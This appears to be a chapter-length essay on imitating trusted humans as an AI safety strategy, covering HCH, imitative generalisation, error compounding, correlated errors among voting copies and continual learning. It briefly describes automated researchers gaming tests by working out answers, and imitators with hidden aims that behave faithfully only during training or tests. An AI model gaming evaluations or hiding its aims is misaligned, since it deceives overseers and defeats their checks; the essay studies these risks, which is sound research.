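When developers reward a model for a high score, it may raise the score in ways nobody wanted, as some automated researchers did when they worked out the answers to test questions. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed training models to do what a trusted person would do. If that person wouldn't cheat or break into other people's computers, an accurate copy shouldn't either. Developers wouldn't have to write down everything the person values, because the copy would learn those values from the person's behaviour. The copy could also work much faster than the person, and developers could run thousands of copies at once.

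Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. An imitator offers this protection only if it makes the decisions the person would make, and it is useful only if those decisions are good. The main proposals differ in which decisions a model has to copy.

### Humans consulting HCH

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described HCH in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh consults it, he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano offered this as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

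Suppose the bridge engineer used such a machine for the county's bridge. She might ask one copy whether three measurements in ten years are enough to rule out slow growth of the crack, a second how much load the girder could carry if the crack spread, and a third how soon inspectors would notice a change. The first copy might ask a fourth how accurate the inspectors' instruments were. Each copy would do a small job, and the engineer would combine the answers.

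Nobody can build perfect copies or an endless supply of them, so Christiano also defined versions that use real programs. In one, a program predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same program. In another, reinforcement learning trains a program to give answers that Hugh would rate highly after consulting it. Neither version can be more capable than the program it uses, and Christiano suspected that the prediction version would be less capable. He also thought that if Hugh is very cautious about what he accepts from his helpers, the result is more likely to reflect his interests but can do less.

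HCH depends on copying how Hugh breaks down an unfamiliar question, what he asks his helpers, and when he rejects their answers. Copying his voice would add almost nothing and could do harm, because Hugh might accept a wrong answer more readily if it sounded like his own thinking.

### Copying people at a keyboard

In *Just imitate humans*, Michael Cohen proposed training a program to imitate a group of people who live in a house with a computer. Developers show the group pictures, videos and sounds and record everything they type in response. The program learns to predict what the group will type next. When its predictions are good enough, the developers stop training it and run many copies at high speed. Cohen thought this would be safe if the recording was long enough, and asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

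The program would have to copy whatever the group would do at a keyboard, including in situations that never arose in the recording. One commenter pointed out that people are mostly harmless when they have little power over others. A recording of the group living quietly in a house might not show what they would do with the influence of thousands of fast copies. Another commenter argued that a program needs much less data to become good at solving problems than to learn every detail of what people value. A program trained on too short a recording might therefore have the group's competence but not its values. If it learned only the group's voice, it would probably be harmless but unable to do the work.

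A third commenter worried that, to predict people well, the program might have to contain a planner whose aims early in training would only roughly resemble a person's. Further training could bring those aims closer to a person's, or it could leave them unchanged and make the planner better at working out what a person would type. Both would improve the predictions equally.

Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve such a subroutine inside the imitator. One reply is that the recordings contain no attempts to seize power, so training would quickly eliminate a program that predicts such attempts. This reply works against a program that shows its aims during training, but not against one that behaves like the group until its circumstances change.

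### Copying what people find plausible

Christiano also proposed a way to use imitation on questions that people can't answer. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* presents a simplified version. Developers can train a model only on questions for which people can recognise a good answer. On harder questions, the model may keep giving the answer a person would give, even if it has learned enough to give a better one. He therefore proposed copying people's sense of which explanations are plausible instead of their answers.

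The post gives the example of sorting photographs of dogs by breed. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, but some new ones show huskies on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. A husky could be a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it could be anything in a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. People would immediately say which rule makes sense, but an ordinary image model might learn either. The engineer's verdicts were ambiguous in the same way, since they fitted both the length rule and the growth rule.

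The method searches for the written instructions *z* with the highest score:

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + the sum over all labelled photographs of log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

*P*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the labels. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability a person would give to label *y* for photograph *x* if they accepted the instructions. Suppose there are 100 photographs and both rules give each correct label a probability of 90%. Both sums are then −10.5, using natural logarithms. If people find the rule about white pixels a thousand times less plausible, its score is 6.9 lower, so the rule about wolf-like dogs is preferred. Four more photographs would be enough evidence to overturn this preference if the white-pixel rule gave their labels a probability of 90% and the other rule gave them 10%.

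The search covers too many instructions for people to rate them all, so models learn to imitate people's ratings. In practice, people would compare two sets of instructions instead of giving a probability. They would then use the winning set to label some of the new photographs, and another model would learn from those labels. At each stage, people supply examples like those the model will face, which avoids distribution shift.

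This method has to copy people's judgments of plausibility, which are given as numbers, so voice plays no part. The main difficulty is that people must understand the instructions. Someone may recognise a husky without being able to explain how, and instructions for predicting a protein's shape might be impossibly long or complicated. The post suggests replacing some of the text with a neural network whose parts carry descriptions, such as "ear detector". But a part that detects snow and is wrongly described as a "husky detector" would do just as well on the labelled photographs. The method relies on people noticing that ears and fur have no effect on that part.

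People can also be wrong about what is plausible. A correct but surprising explanation would start with a low score, and only strong evidence could overcome that.

### Recording researchers at work

A finished paper leaves out most of the work that produced it, so another proposal is for alignment researchers to record that work. They could save the edit histories of their documents and code, their screens and keystrokes, and their meetings. They could also talk through their reasoning as they go. One researcher who tried this estimated that it would add 10% to 20% to the time their work takes. A model trained on these records might look at a half-finished document and predict what its author would add or delete next, instead of writing a complete paper from start to finish.

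The argument for safety is that training a model to continue a researcher's work gives it less incentive to cheat than training it to win the researcher's approval. Its ability would probably level off at or below the researcher's, but many fast copies could do far more work than the researcher. The records of researchers' work might also speed up safety research without giving the same advantage to the rest of AI research.

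A model could learn to turn rough notes into a polished post by copying little more than the writer's voice. To do research independently, it would have to copy how a researcher chooses what to try, notices that it isn't working and changes course. The success of models trained on reasoning traces is encouraging. But DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, and recording that much human work would be slow and intrusive.

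### Errors in a tree of copies

Suppose each person in an HCH tree asks three helpers, down to four levels below the top. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and any wrong answer spoils the result, the probability that the tree succeeds is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%.

| Levels below the top | Answers | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.1% errors |
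|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 69% |
| 6 | 1,093 | 0.002% | 34% |

These errors could come from bad copying or from Hugh himself. A copy that agreed with Hugh 99% of the time would be far more faithful than any in the experiments on survey respondents or scientists, but a tree of this size made of such copies would still usually fail.

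The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody ever notices a wrong answer. If each copy notices and corrects half of the wrong answers it receives, the tree with 121 answers succeeds 88% of the time, and correcting nine in ten raises that to 98.6%. With three helpers each, errors stop building up from level to level once copies let through fewer than one in three of the wrong answers they receive. The tree's success therefore depends heavily on how well copies recognise mistakes, which requires judgment.

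Repeating each step can also remove errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked a model for each move separately, and repeated the request until one answer led every other by *k* votes. They also discarded replies with warning signs such as bad formatting, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too.

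If a single reply is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). For *p* = 99%, requiring a lead of two votes lowers the chance of error from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Doing this for every answer in the HCH tree would raise the chance of success from 30% to almost 99%. With a required lead of four votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake would also be about 99%.

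This is impressive evidence that a model that sometimes makes mistakes can still complete a long task. But Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps in advance, and a program could tell whether two replies named the same move. Hugh's copies would have to decide how to divide a question, and might give several reasonable answers to it. The formula also assumes that the replies are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

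### Errors in a chain of actions

Errors can also build up when a copy carries out a long series of actions, because each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. For example, recordings of a good driver rarely show a car that has drifted towards the edge of the road. If a model trained on them makes a small mistake and ends up there, it may not have learned how to steer back.

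Let *T* be the number of actions and *ε* the probability that the copy acts differently from the expert in situations the expert would normally meet. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that the copy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *εT*², if the worst possible action has a penalty of 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. The probability that the copy makes its first mistake at action *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it gets that action and all the remaining *T* − *t* wrong. For small *ε*, the expected number of wrong actions is about *εT*²/2.

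The table assumes a copy that goes wrong once in every thousand actions.

| Actions | Expected wrong actions if the copy never recovers | If it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

An expert can improve the copy by correcting it during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, in which the copy acts and the expert then states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the copy and repeat. The copy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. The researchers tested DAgger on two video games, including one in which the copy steered a racing car.

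With enough rounds of correction, the copy does worse than the expert by at most about *uεT*. Here *ε* is the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake could add to this gap if the expert took over immediately afterwards. When the expert can put things right within a few steps, *u* stays small and the gap grows in proportion to *T*. When even the expert can't recover, as when the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than it was without corrections. Corrections also take the expert's time, which would be a serious limit if a thousand copies were each working a hundred times as fast as the expert.

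Later theory is more favorable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that its total error need only grow in proportion to *T*, even without corrections, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model can represent the expert exactly. When they copied programs that controlled a simulated walker and played an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer tasks.

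A copy of a person is unlikely to meet those conditions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that can't represent the expert exactly, perhaps because they are too small or because the expert had information they lack. They measured error as the distance between the model's probabilities for whole sequences and the expert's. Ordinary next-token training can then produce a model whose error exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, though better methods could in principle avoid growth that fast. A model trained on the engineer's files can't represent her exactly, because it has no access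 to what she hears when a lorry crosses the deck.

### Why voting among copies helps little

Voting improved chess models because weak players tended to make different mistakes, but copies of one person are more likely to make the same mistakes. If the engineer wrongly believed that long cracks are always dangerous, each faithful copy of her would believe it too, and a hundred copies would all vote to close the county's bridge.

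Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families of models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* voters' mistakes have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

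effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In the main test the correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine equally accurate models that made their mistakes independently would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the items Kohli chose, so some of these mistakes may be reasonable alternative readings. But the models also provided only about two effective votes in a test of which of two responses is better.

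Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Mistakes also overlap when a single model makes repeated attempts. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a model's systematic mistakes recur despite random variation between attempts, and with a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards, did not fix this in tests on competition mathematics.

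Suppose instead that all the HCH tree's errors come from one blind spot of Hugh's, which affects 1% of the questions people ask the tree. The tree then succeeds 99% of the time instead of 30%, because the errors happen together. But asking again or adding voters would never correct the remaining 1%, and because all the voters would agree, there would be no sign of an error. A tree of imperfect copies would probably have some errors that voting removes and some that it can't.

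An obvious remedy is to imitate several people who disagree. This restores some independence but gives up relying on one trusted person's judgment, and someone has to decide whom to include. People's mistakes also overlap, since human annotators in Kohli's tests provided the equivalent of four to six independent votes.

### Learning after the copy is made

A person who works on a problem for years comes to think differently. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model trained to imitate someone can't reproduce this change once its weights are fixed. It might imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate his learning well enough to follow him through years of building a new field.

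Byrnes illustrates the point with a program that learns an Atari game. The program starts by playing at random and adjusts its internal numbers over a million rounds until it plays well. Developers could train a language model on the whole process to predict the program's moves. Once they stop training it, however, the model would have to reproduce a million rounds of adjustments without adjusting its own internal numbers. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a learning process leads is to run it, which would no longer be imitation.

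Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it a linear algebra textbook to read. A person could work through the book over several months, because each chapter changes how they understand the next. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the book's ideas, because its understanding would stay the same from page to page. Nobody had run this experiment when he wrote.

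Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a model can write explanations for itself as it reads and then build on them, much as a person builds on what they have learned. Further training could teach it to write explanations that are especially useful to it. The same commenter suspected that automating AI research wouldn't require a model to invent anything as new as linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. Others suggested regularly retraining the model on what it has worked out. Byrnes doesn't rule that out, but says the learning would then come from the retraining, not from imitating a person.

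If Byrnes is right, developers who want a copy of a person to keep learning have to give up some safety. They would trust the copy because it does what the person would do. After a year of retraining on its own work, it would have changed in ways that depended on the training method, and nobody could compare it with what the person would have become.

HCH may avoid part of this problem because each copy handles only a small question and then stops. That works if someone can divide the larger question into pieces that a newcomer can understand. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess a new result in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Copies of an expert start with more knowledge than those workers, but they would face a similar difficulty if the question required ideas that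 the expert had not yet learned.

### Trusting a copy because it sounds right

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of assessing work. Someone deciding whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check what it says or look at who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both. They also have good reason to think that a colleague was honestly trying to get their research right. They may not have that reassurance about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself.

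A good imitation of an expert's voice makes it harder to tell whether the model also has the expert's judgment. Among people, writing like an expert is some evidence of thinking like one, because both normally take years to learn. Fine-tuning can produce the writing without the thinking, as it did in a small model whose answers crowd workers rated as equal to ChatGPT's. An overseer who reads a safety plan in the style of a colleague they have trusted for ten years may trust the model just as much, without evidence that it shares the colleague's judgment.

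Carlsmith sees a possible shortcut. Suppose Bob is one of the best alignment researchers. If a model trained on Bob's work reliably produced research as good as his, and people had reason to trust it to act like Bob even where they couldn't check the results, they could hand over a great deal of research to it. He calls it "a very open question" whether this would work with the amount of data that exists about any real Bob, but thinks experiments could help answer it.

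Those experiments would have to compare the copy with Bob on new decisions. Even then, a model with hidden aims might behave like Bob only when a situation looked like a test. Researchers also disagree about whose alignment research is good, so they might not agree on whom to copy.

### Asking the person when the copy is unsure

One way to limit the damage from a bad imitator is to have it ask the person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers many possible models of the person. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do.

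Suppose the imitator is considering two models of the bridge engineer. For the county's bridge, the model that follows the length rule gives "closed" a probability of 95%, while the one that follows the growth rule gives "open" 95%. If the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model gives to each verdict, both verdicts get 5%, so it decides by itself 10% of the time and asks her the other 90%. For a bridge with a long, growing crack, both models give "closed" 95% and "open" 5%. The lowest probabilities then add up to 100%, so the imitator doesn't ask.

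Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability is also bounded when the imitator is in charge. This would help prevent disasters. The imitator also quickly comes to query the person less often, so the person doesn't have to supervise everything forever. But the models the imitator considers have to include a good enough model of the person. A single fine-tuned network may have learned the length rule instead, in which case it would close the bridge with full confidence and never query the person.

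*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead has a program act by itself when a situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and consult a mentor otherwise. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would, with the total extra risk shrinking towards zero as the task gets longer. Whether this works depends on how the program measures closeness. If it compared the wording of the files, it would rate the county's bridge as very similar to the engineer's other cases of long cracks, but if it compared changes in crack length, it would classify the bridge as new.

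Asking the person corrects a copy that would have decided differently from them, but it does not correct the person's own mistakes.

### Research that people can check

People can check the results of some work directly, whoever or whatever produced them. Carlsmith divides alignment research on this basis. *Empirical* research, such as measuring how often a model deceives its users, resembles ordinary science. Researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and test their explanations with further experiments. *Conceptual* research includes describing dangers that nobody can yet test for and arguing that an overall safety plan is sound. People can assess it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

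He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work, because people have long experience judging experiments and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same problem in fields such as medicine. He expects safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to require conceptual work too. But he is cautiously hopeful that developers can build a safe AI researcher, as good as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances. Automated empirical researchers could then test ways of supervising conceptual work, for instance by studying how reliably people judge arguments with an AI's help.

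Under this division, imitation matters least for empirical research, where it is also easiest to test. An AI doing empirical research doesn't have to think like Bob if its experiments hold up, and the automated teams at Anthropic found good methods by trial and error. A copy of Bob's judgment would be most useful for conceptual questions, because nobody can check those answers directly. For the same reason, a model that had copied only his voice could go unnoticed for longest on those questions. The TASTE results on research proposals give little reason to think that models already share this kind of judgment.

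Some conceptual questions can later be tested by experiment. Carlsmith gives the example of early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, which researchers can now partly test because models have improved. Developers could use such cases to test a copy of an expert. They would build the copy, including its base model, only from text written before the experiments, and ask it which proposals would work. They could then compare its answers with what Bob thought at the time and with the experimental results.
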